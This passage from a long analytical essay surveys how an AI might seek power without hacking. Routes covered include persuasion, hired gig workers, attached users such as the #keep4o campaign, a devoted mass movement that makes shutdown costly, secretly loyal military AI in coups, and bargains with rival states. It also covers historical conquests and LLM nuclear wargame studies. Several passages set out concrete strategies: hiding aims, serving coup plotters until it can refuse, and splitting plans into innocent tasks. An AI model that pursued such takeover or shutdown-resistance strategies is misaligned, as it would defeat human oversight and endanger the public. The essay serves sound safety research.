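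Such a society would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of controlling AI. Kokotajlo argues that the key moment is when it becomes too late to prevent a takeover, which could come long before the takeover itself. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve too. He gives only a 5% chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment.

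In a follow-up comment, Kokotajlo imagines a group that uses a persuasion tool on itself as a joke, comes to believe in whatever strange goal the tool promotes, and keeps using it to avoid wavering. The group then conquers everyone else. All its soldiers, managers and planners are human, and the AI makes no plans of its own. Kokotajlo counts this as an atypical AI takeover, but later called the essay's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", a mistake. The scenario seems closer to disempowerment, since people would still hold the power and no AI would stop them from switching the tool off, though they wouldn't want to.

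The 2026 experiments give only limited reassurance about this scenario. Campaigns struggle because strangers ignore them, but members of a movement are eager to listen. Although the effect of one conversation fades in ten months, that matters less if people come back for another every morning.

Values could change even more slowly, through culture. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A misaligned AI could promote its values openly in these conversations, or take them for granted. When it helped write wedding speeches, school essays and advice for managers, it could treat overruling an AI as slightly rude, like reading someone else's letters. Values shift from one generation to the next anyway, so few people would see this as an attack. It might also be less risky for the AI than trying to seize power, because the AI would still gain something from partial success and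 might lose nothing if it failed.

The covert experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that such nudging has a weak effect over eight weeks, but that is too short a period to tell us much about decades. People forget and hear other views, so it would be absurd to extrapolate from one percentage point every eight weeks to 65 points in ten years. But a child who grew up with the AI would have no earlier opinion to return to.

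### Resistance, rivals and slow feedback

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend, who thought society would push back. If an AI finds a flaw in software, the same attack works on every copy until somebody fixes it, but people talk to one another, notice strange events and become suspicious.

Experiments suggest that warning people about AI, or teaching them about it, makes them somewhat harder for it to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception of theirs with ChatGPT. A short warning beforehand that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive, and people who saw it argued back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little teaching about AI also helps. These defences take little effort, but the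 warning still left almost three quarters of the effect in place. The warning would also work equally well against an AI that was telling the truth, as ChatGPT was here.

People don't seem to be wary of AI persuasion by default. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, so they didn't rehearse their own side. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't made it less persuasive either.

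Rival persuaders may protect people better, because two parties with equally good AI can each answer the other's claims. People can also use their own AI to check what they hear, as Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that equal access could give power to the companies that supply the AI, because those companies decide what their models will argue for. If both parties used the same misaligned model, it could argue honestly for each of them on taxes and still give both the same bad advice about regulating AI.

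An AI also needs practice to get good at persuasion, and some kinds are hard to practise. A developer can measure how far a 14-minute chat moved someone's opinion and train the model on thousands of such results. But loyalty takes years to show, and there are few heads of government to practise on. A commenter on the forum essay adds that persuading others has helped people survive and reproduce for a very long time, so humans are probably much closer to the limit of ability in persuasion than in mathematics.

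Another commenter suggests that an AI could get around slow feedback by simulating a person and testing thousands of arguments on the copy. That should work if the simulation is accurate, but human minds are hard to simulate, and so far chatbots given personal details about someone have been hardly more persuasive. An AI that works with the same executive every day for three years would learn about only one person, but it would see how that person reacts to thousands of pieces of advice. It could lie just once in those years and otherwise give helpful, correct advice.

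## Who would work for an AI that seeks power, and why?

A human ally is someone who advances an AI's aims, knowingly or not. The motive may be pay, belief, advantage or fear. An executive who has taken an AI's advice for years could be one, and can sign contracts, hire people and testify in court, which the AI can't do in its own right. An AI that avoided hacking would need human allies more than one that could seize machines, because people control access to buildings and machines, cast the votes and hold most of the weapons.

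| Ally | What they could do that software can't | What would probably make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hired workers who don't know who employs them | Carry parcels, install equipment, turn up in person with an ID | Missed pay, or a task that is plainly criminal |
| People attached to a particular AI | Vote, protest, and threaten to leave as customers | A replacement they like, or evidence that the AI manipulated them |
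| Believers that AI should rule or succeed humanity | Take serious risks for no pay, such as leaking a model's weights from inside a company | Deciding that this AI isn't the wise successor they had in mind |
| Opportunists | Lend the AI money, a respectable name or a political party | Signs that it is losing, or better terms elsewhere |
| Officials and company leaders who think the AI serves them | Give orders that soldiers, staff and suppliers normally obey | Discovering that it has aims of its own |

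Hired workers are the easiest people for the AI to recruit and replace, but each can do very little to help it. A head of government can help it far more, but also has the most to lose if the AI's plans turn out to differ from what they expected.

### Workers who don't know their employer

AI agents can already hire people, as Luna did for its shop in San Francisco. RentAHuman, a website launched for this purpose in February 2026, lets an agent search for workers, post a paid task and put the money in escrow without a person using the site on its behalf.

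*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. At least 99 came through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't show that AI systems posted the tasks. Two of the accounts looked like agents acting for themselves. "Cursor Agent" was handing out parts of a larger job, and "Clawdia" requested an urgent delivery. The researchers couldn't rule out a human operator behind either account.

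Workers also had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI had posted a task. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through the software channels. Workers saw the task but not its purpose, which could help an AI split a suspicious plan into tasks that look innocent. One person might photograph a gate, another rent a van and a third deliver a box, each for about $25, the median price on the site, and none of them would have much reason to refuse.

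Some tasks were suspicious on their own, such as impersonating someone or opening fraudulent accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 tasks with one false alarm, but they found no such screening on the site. Screening would be less effective against a plan split into tasks that each look harmless.

So far the site has had many more people willing to work than tasks for them. Its 303 tasks drew almost 51,000 applications. Only 37 tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). According to heise online's *Rent a human*, both people and AI agents post tasks, and some of the tasks are nonsense, probably meant to feed the hype.

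A later audit gives a better idea of what agents might want from people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) looked at 981 listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Posters the site labelled as agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75% of their listings, compared with 55% for posters labelled human. The labels may be wrong, and the audit covers what posters asked for, not what workers did. RentAHuman itself mentions live experiments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

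This is still far from organised service to an AI's aims. The workers are running errands, and they stay loyal only while they are paid. If the site closes the AI's account, the AI loses all of them at once, and investigators have the payment records.

### People who won't let a chatbot go

People have already campaigned to keep an AI running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and sometimes flattering style, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Sam Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. It retired GPT-4o from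 ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence on it. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 29% users' rights. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Wu's percentages are approximate because the posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute.

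Some campaigners' demands matter more here than the number of campaigners. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition, called on OpenAI to open-source the model, which would mean publishing its weights. A misaligned AI that wanted to escape its developer would want the same thing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users built their own imitations before the model's retirement.

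*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A company trains a model that people like, some of them come to love it, and they resist when the company tries to remove it, even if the AI never planned for this.

But the campaigners wanted GPT-4o for themselves, and many objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. Wu and Lai studied what users wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the model encouraged any of it. Nothing suggests that the campaigners were carrying out a project of GPT-4o's.

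They also lost. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, enough for a loud campaign but apparently not enough to save a product. The reversal in August shows that a company may give way when its paying customers are angry and doing so is easy, but it is weak evidence of how a company would act if it believed its model was dangerous.

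Some users have developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot caused or worsened the problem, since people with these conditions use ChatGPT too.

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had spent three weeks convincing a recruiter near Toronto that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the internet. With its encouragement, he wrote to warn security agencies. He stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini, which replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. He put a lot of work into something a chatbot suggested, but that work served no visible aim of the chatbot's, and an AI secretly seeking power would be unlikely to want its followers to contact security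 agencies.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* claims that people with "AI psychosis" act in the interest of AIs, or at least of chatbot personas that spread from user to user, but it gives no data for this. Even if the claim is sometimes true, people in that state tend to alarm their families and have trouble keeping a job, so they would make poor agents for a plan that took years. One commenter has the impression that people who fall in love with chatbots are rarely the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI.

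### A movement that makes shutdown costly

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that an AI could unite such people into a much stronger force. The essay assumes an AI that understands history and psychology extremely well, can plan far ahead, and can talk freely to huge numbers of people. But it can't yet seize factories or power stations without a serious risk that people will notice and shut it down. It runs well only in a few large data centres, so it can't copy itself to safety. And some technical obstacle prevents it from quickly becoming capable enough to overcome these limits.

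The main danger to such an AI is that people will switch it off. If it tried to build a drone factory, people would notice long before it had enough drones. It could try to win over a few people at the company that runs it, but this might split the company, and legislators or foreign governments could still step in. The author therefore expects the AI to build a broad base of human support first and pursue physical power later. In the hospital example, the AI was worth removing if *q* × *H* was greater than *R*, the downside of removing it. A movement with millions of members increases *R* because a government that shut down the AI would face their opposition.

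The author expects the AI to attract different people for different reasons, rather than convert everybody with one irresistible message. The most devoted followers would see the AI as something like a god. More sceptical supporters would treat this as a metaphor for a partnership that makes everyone richer. The most cynical would conclude that the AI will win anyway, so they had better be on its side. The more sophisticated supporters have a reason not to correct the others, because the simpler beliefs keep the movement strong. A related post, *Stratified Memes*, describes how they come to see these beliefs as "noble lies".

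The movement would also get help from people who don't believe in it. A company that earns money from devoted users would be slow to interfere with whatever keeps them devoted. Democracies protect religious and political groups, and would find it awkward to make an exception. If members did well in business or government, ambitious people would join for their own benefit. One version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* estimates that 25–30% of the public readily adopts fanatical beliefs, but this figure comes from a loose reading of history and isn't supported by data.

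The author is "very uncertain" about all this and raises several objections. The argument depends on a long period in which AI is good at influencing people but bad at seizing infrastructure. The author concedes this but notes that some people have won over whole nations without being able to hack anything. The argument also depends on one AI, or close to it, being far ahead. If many AI systems were able to take power, one of them would probably try a quicker method. The author rates this condition only 2 on a scale where 10 is most favourable to the threat.

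The author argues that building a movement would be less risky for the AI than seizing infrastructure. People watch for open threats and pay less attention to slow changes in belief, so the AI could nearly always find some small, safe step to take next. The people best placed to stop the movement early work for the company that profits from it, and some of them may share its philosophy. The author also argues that the followers' happiness wouldn't make the movement harmless, because the AI would keep them happy only for as long as it needed their consent.

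A movement could backfire because public devotion to an AI is evidence that something is wrong. Such devotion increases *q*, the probability people assign to the system being dangerous, as well as *R*. The author doesn't discuss this effect, but the #keep4o campaign had a little of it. Wu notes that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. A movement that worshipped an AI would worry many more people.

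The persuasion experiments can't show whether such a movement would last, because none of them tested people who keep persuading one another.

The author gives the highest score, 8 out of 10, to how unthinkable it already is to shut AI down. That score reflects money, politics and ordinary dependence, not worship, so handover may already achieve much of what the movement is supposed to achieve.

Some people, including some in the AI industry, believe AI should succeed humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for such a succession rather than fear it. But supporters of succession argue for it in public and generally hope for a wise or benevolent successor, which is very different from obeying a particular AI. One commenter on the essay suggests that companies could reassure people who care about AI welfare by promising to store retired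 models without running them. *Save GPT-4o* notes that Anthropic has already promised to preserve its models' weights, and asks OpenAI for more.

The same commenter expects at least one AI company to try something like this to turn public opinion in its favour. The movement would then begin as a human project, and its members would have trouble telling whose aims they were serving.

### Backing ambitious people

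Instead of building a mass movement, an AI could also help a few people who want power for themselves. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that this would be enough, because a dictator can order the construction of whatever the AI needs to operate without people. Stalin, for example, had the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. AI surveillance would help dictators check that their subordinates obey them, which has always been difficult.

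The friend whose objections prompted the essay thinks there is something like an efficient market for power. Just as a bargain in a financial market soon disappears because other buyers notice it, a person who rises quickly in politics attracts rivals who copy their successful methods and opponents who unite against them. On this view, even Hitler and Lenin never fully took over, since they had to work within limits that other people set.

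The author replies that those limits left dictators with more than enough power for an AI's purposes. Luck matters, but an AI could wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did through years of failure until a war provided one. It could also help create the opportunity, as Lenin advised revolutionaries to do, or rely on AI to cause a crisis through mass unemployment. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which the author takes as evidence of skill, while admitting that Napoleon was more of an opportunist.

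This evidence is weaker than it looks, because thousands of people have written plans for seizing power and hardly anyone reads the ones that failed. One proposed answer is for the AI to back many people at once. Suppose it backs 20 people, each with a 2% chance of taking over a country and a 10% chance of exposing the AI. If the outcomes for different people are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one takes over a country, but an 88% chance that at least one exposes the AI.

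The AI could reduce that risk by telling them nothing. If they think they just have an unusually good adviser, each might have only a 1% chance of exposing it, and the chance that at least one of them does drops to 18%. But they would have no reason to feel grateful or obedient, and the AI could steer them only through advice they wanted to take anyway.

Society would push back most strongly if everyone had equally good AI. One commenter expects that more people would then compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Another fears that the owners of the most expensive machines would keep the best AI for themselves. This disagreement matters more than the one about Lenin, because an AI gains little by backing a candidate if every rival has equally good advice.

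The essay's first candidates are the heads of AI companies. The author points out that they could hide spyware in the code their models write. That would be hacking, so this part of the argument would fail if cyber offence proved hard. But these executives could also help an AI gain power without hacking.

### Leaders who no longer need other people

A leader who tries to seize power illegally normally needs help, and the helpers can refuse. Researchers at Forethought examine what happens once AI can replace those helpers. They worry mainly that people such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could use AI to stage a coup.

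A few soldiers can carry out a coup if the rest of the army stands aside. According to Forethought, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But in mature democracies, soldiers generally stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of warning somebody, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true chance is higher, but large plots are still hard to keep secret.

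A thousand copies of one AI would probably all decide the same way. If they replaced the people who carry out orders, a coup would be harder than it is now if the AI reliably refused illegal orders, but there would be nobody left to refuse if it obeyed them.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, only one of which is hacking. The AI might openly answer to one person. A president could argue that robot soldiers should obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might buy them before anyone had settled what they should do if an order broke the law. The AI could instead have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army while actually serving someone else. A plotter could also hack military robots. Finally, a company with a huge lead in AI could secretly build weapons in automated factories.

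A secret loyalty in an army's weapons could originate at an AI company. The company's head could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems, then order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Those systems would pass it on to their successors, and eventually a defence contractor might use one of them to design drones. The army's inspectors might test the drones thoroughly and still find nothing, because the company's AI would be better than theirs. In 2025 Forethought judged that such loyalties were still crude, easy to discover and hard to insert without colleagues noticing. It expects all three to change once AI does most of the research.

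Forethought compares a secret loyalty with scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. Nobody gives a scheming AI its hidden aim on purpose, but it behaves much like a secretly loyal one, so a plotter would find it hard to be sure which they had created.

Nobody has staged a coup of this kind. Forethought assumes in its scenarios that AI surpasses top human experts at planning and weapons development. In most of the military scenarios, it also assumes that armies have already deployed fully autonomous weapons.

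### When a human coup becomes an AI takeover

Suppose a president seizes power with robot soldiers and later orders half of them to be scrapped. If the robots comply, this is a human takeover, because one person can still overrule the AI even though almost everyone else has lost power. If the robots refuse and nobody can make them obey, it is an AI takeover. That takeover happened before the refusal, when the AI first became able to refuse and get away with it. The president may have ruled for years without knowing this, because an AI that was waiting to disobey would have followed the same orders as an obedient one.

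Forethought thinks a coup that relies on an AI that hides its misalignment might well succeed "temporarily", until the AI takes power for itself. Plotters would be much less likely to use an AI that was obviously misaligned.

People plotting a coup with an AI's help would struggle to find out whether it is loyal to them. They can't ask outside experts to look for hidden loyalties without revealing the plot. If they have trained the AI to deceive everyone else, they have to trust that it isn't also deceiving them. Once they have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused to join the coup, they have also lost the people who could have helped them resist the AI. A power-seeking AI could therefore do well by serving the plotters loyally until the coup was over.

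An AI that seeks power could also suggest a coup itself. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of a US government AI project fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He later surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Forethought presents this as a story about human ambition, but the events would look the same if the adviser had been seeking that outcome all along.

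Some of Forethought's safeguards would help in both cases. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A misaligned model would then control only part of the force, unless the other suppliers' models were also misaligned and cooperated with it. Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which should stop a president whose AI is honest. But a misaligned AI might also refuse, and then be given more authority because its refusal made it seem trustworthy.

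## Could an AI gain power from conflicts between people?

People who plot a coup give AI more power so they can beat other people, and governments may do the same to beat other governments. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described three ways such rivalry could help a misaligned AI. Rival states could build automated armies out of fear of each other, a state that had fallen behind could accept an AI's help, and discontented groups could rally around an AI. The AI wouldn't need to be stronger than all of humanity, because people would be using much of their strength against each other.

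### An arms race

Shulman expects advanced AI and robots to make industry grow extraordinarily fast, and the capacity to make weapons would grow with it. A major power that stayed out of this expansion would be helpless against one that joined it. Every government would prefer not to be overthrown by AI, but if governments can't give each other credible assurances, each may authorise automated factories and then automated armies.

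A country that is a year or two ahead of its rivals can put off building a dangerous robot army and still feel safe. Once its rivals catch up, waiting looks reckless, and leaders may take the kind of risk that has led to wars before. Declining to build an army might not help much, because AI would already be running the factories and could use them to make weapons.

Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of all the robots. Shulman replied that in this scenario the AI systems have already subverted the software that supervises them, so they can corrupt whatever goes into the robots. The scenario is weaker without that step, but governments would still build the factories and armies themselves, and they might give control of them to an AI that had hidden its aims well.

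### A bargain with a country that has fallen behind

Shulman suggests that if the US and its allies were in the lead, an AI could approach the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China. It would offer them technology to catch up, and in return ask for workers and sites to build robots or server farms that it would control. Shulman thinks the knowledge on offer could be "worth as much as the planet". The leaders would have little reason to trust the AI, so it might start with something they could check, such as a working design. It could also warn them that another government might accept if they refused.

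Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he could imagine an AI pretending to be a crime syndicate that needed servers.

The AI in this story has already escaped and copied its weights to other machines. Without hacking, it would have trouble keeping its side of the bargain. An AI that runs on a US company's servers would have to send its designs through conversations the company can read, and the company could switch it off halfway through. Somebody might leak or publish its weights, but then the foreign government could run its own copy of the AI and tell it to produce the designs. The AI could then bargain only by holding back its best work and hoping that nobody found a way to train it to stop.

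### A coalition of the discontented

Shulman compares an AI to the Spanish conquistadors in Mexico. The conquistadors won local battles with better weapons, but they would have lost to a united empire. They won because groups that resented Aztec rule joined them. An AI with a major technical advantage could attract allies in the same way, and they would do much of the work of subjugating everyone else.

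The AI would need fewer allies if it made each one stronger. Shulman mentions the US invasions of Iraq, where he thinks better-aimed weapons helped produce a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1. The AI could improve the aim of weapons its allies already owned, which would be quicker than building new ones. It might also find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to retaliate.

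Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat a much better-armed opponent. Shulman answered that US forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but couldn't suppress local resistance within the legal and ethical limits they observed. An AI might have no such limits, and it could watch people through billions of phones. If their government had already surrendered, it could order phone companies to cooperate, so the AI might not need to hack the phones.

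### What is left without threats and hacking?

Shulman adds threats to all three mechanisms. An AI that could make a biological weapon capable of killing most people could deter governments from destroying its data centres. It could promise to spare those who surrendered, or threaten individual leaders. He says the weapon alone wouldn't be enough for a takeover but could hold off many countermeasures.

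An AI could make such a threat without hacking, though it would need laboratories and people as well as knowledge. Once it made the threat, it could no longer pretend to be a useful tool.

| | What hacking adds | What is left without hacking or threats |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Control over the software that supervises AI and runs the robots | Governments still build the machines and may put a misaligned AI in charge of them |
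| Bargain | A way for the AI to leave its developer and deliver what it promised | An offer the AI can't keep unless somebody releases it or stops monitoring it |
| Coalition | Secrets about leaders, and a way to disable the forces of those who refuse | Technology, money and persuasion, against opponents whose armies still work |

Ruling out hacking weakens the bargain scenario the most and the arms race scenario the least. In an arms race, people would give the AI power mainly because they fear a rival, so the AI would only have to seem trustworthy. A coalition could still form, but the AI would need a large advantage in something other than hacking, and historical cases are a rough guide to how large.

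### Cortés, Afonso and the East India Company

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues that taking over the world doesn't require first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He says he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading some history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

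Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By the time he besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, tens of thousands of native soldiers were fighting on his side and made up most of his army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. The Spaniards supplied steel, horses and guns.

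The Spaniards had also brought smallpox, which killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. After the victory, Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had joined him against a ruler they hated, which they hadn't expected.

Patel's own example is the British East India Company, which is closer to the legal routes an AI might take. The Company had traded in India for about a century and a half before its victory at Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its soldiers there, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. But Mir Jafar, a general on the other side, had agreed to hold his troops back in return for the throne of Bengal. The Company gave him the throne and removed him three years later. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped it build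 an army of about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, by 1803.

These cases show that a newcomer can conquer a country mainly with local soldiers and money. They are weaker evidence that an AI could, because the conquistadors had some help that an AI would lack.

Disease is the most obvious difference between the conquistadors' situation and an AI's. An AI wouldn't bring an epidemic by accident, so it would have to make one, which brings back the threats discussed earlier. But disease didn't help the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced larger forces, and by 1513 he had completed a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He is only a partial precedent for takeover without disease, because he mostly took ports, which a fleet can supply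 and defend, and not whole empires.

The Europeans also had a secure home. The Aztecs couldn't sail to Spain, so Cortés could lose hundreds of men in 1520 and still get more. An AI's data centres, however, are in countries whose governments could send in the police. The AI would have a comparable refuge only after a state gave it one, which is what it would ask for in Shulman's bargain.

The Aztecs had no earlier experience of Europeans and had to guess what Cortés wanted, whereas people have been writing about AI takeover for decades. This probably helps, but the Indian case suggests it may not help enough. Rulers in Bengal had known the East India Company for generations, but they kept making deals with it because they were more worried about each other.

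Anyone who counted only famous winners such as Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso would also greatly overestimate how often a small expedition succeeds. In 1528, for example, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with a few hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland are known to have reached Mexico.

An AI would have an advantage that Cortés and the other men lacked, because copies of it could advise both sides of a war at the same time.

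### Language models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put AI models in charge of both sides of simulated wars. Over 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose what they would actually do from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side.

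The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. None of them chose any of the eight options that gave something up, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation had escalated its choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and always lost, but in games with one, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of the time.

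The rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would therefore usually lose territory. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

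A much larger test produced less aggressive answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and gave them to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

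These percentages aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a game contains many decisions and counts as nuclear if any one of them is. But both studies tested GPT-5.2, and it seems to matter a lot whether a model is answering one question or trying to win a game that rewards escalation.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the US. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when they played the US. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding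 that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

This is a good reason not to let a model manage a crisis, and an adviser that recommends nuclear threats this readily could make a war more likely. But the experiments provide very little evidence about power-seeking. The models pursued aims that researchers gave them, on behalf of real or imaginary states, and had no way to gain anything for themselves. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether the models were more warlike than people would be. An AI that secretly wanted power might instead give calm, excellent advice until a government let it do more.

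Payne's games also pitted each model against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. This doesn't show that AI systems would refuse to take each other's side, because these copies had no shared aim to cooperate on.

### Can governments hold each other back?

All governments would lose from an AI takeover, so they have a reason to stop racing towards superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this as a game in which two states each choose to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

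Some invented payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country and losing it is worth −10. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win. An AI takeover is worth −100 to everyone, and its probability is the same whether one country races or both do.

| | If the chance of AI takeover is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0 | 0 |
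| A country races alone | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| Its rival races alone | −14.5 | −28 |

At 5%, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. At 20%, a country would rather pause, as long as its rival pauses too. Above the switching point of about 9%, neither country wants to start a race, but each will still join one that the other has started. Each therefore needs a way to check that the other has paused more than it needs to be persuaded to pause.

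Whether leaders race their rivals to develop AI depends on how likely they think an AI takeover is, which gives a misaligned AI another reason to behave well. If its good record persuades them that the chance of a takeover is 5%, they will race.

Threats could restrain leaders who don't fear losing control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that seems about to dominate through AI endangers its rivals whether or not it can control what it builds. If it can, they write, its advantage could be like that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. They therefore expect rivals to threaten to sabotage the project, from covert cyberattacks on training to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations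 between the leading powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

Such a system would also make Shulman's bargain less attractive. If North Korea let an AI run a large server farm, other countries would have a strong reason to destroy the farm.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the system is stable only if each side can see what the others are building and sabotage it, though states could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons for more scepticism. Deterrence works only on leaders who already believe in the threat, and there may always be one who doesn't know about it. Better chips and algorithms will probably also make the arrangement temporary. To stay competitive under it, a country needs AI that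 strongly favours its own side and monitors rivals, and training AI to do this might make it more inclined to seek power.

Sabotage could also start the war that it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, more likely to turn into a war. Governments at war would be under even more pressure to hand decisions to machines.

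A leading country could try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways to do this that are hard to fake or undo. For example, the country could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or use hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. If its rivals believed the country, they would have less need for an army they couldn't control or an AI offering to help them catch up.

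On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Its core principle is that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants the compact agreed during its G20 presidency in 2027.

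Quick reporting would be especially useful against an AI that approached several governments, because a government that refused its offer could warn the others. But such reporting is still only a proposal, and North Korea isn't in the G20.

### Would AI systems sell each other out?

People might also be able to exploit conflicts between AI systems. Forethought advises buying military AI from several suppliers, but this would fail if misaligned models from all of them made a deal with each other.

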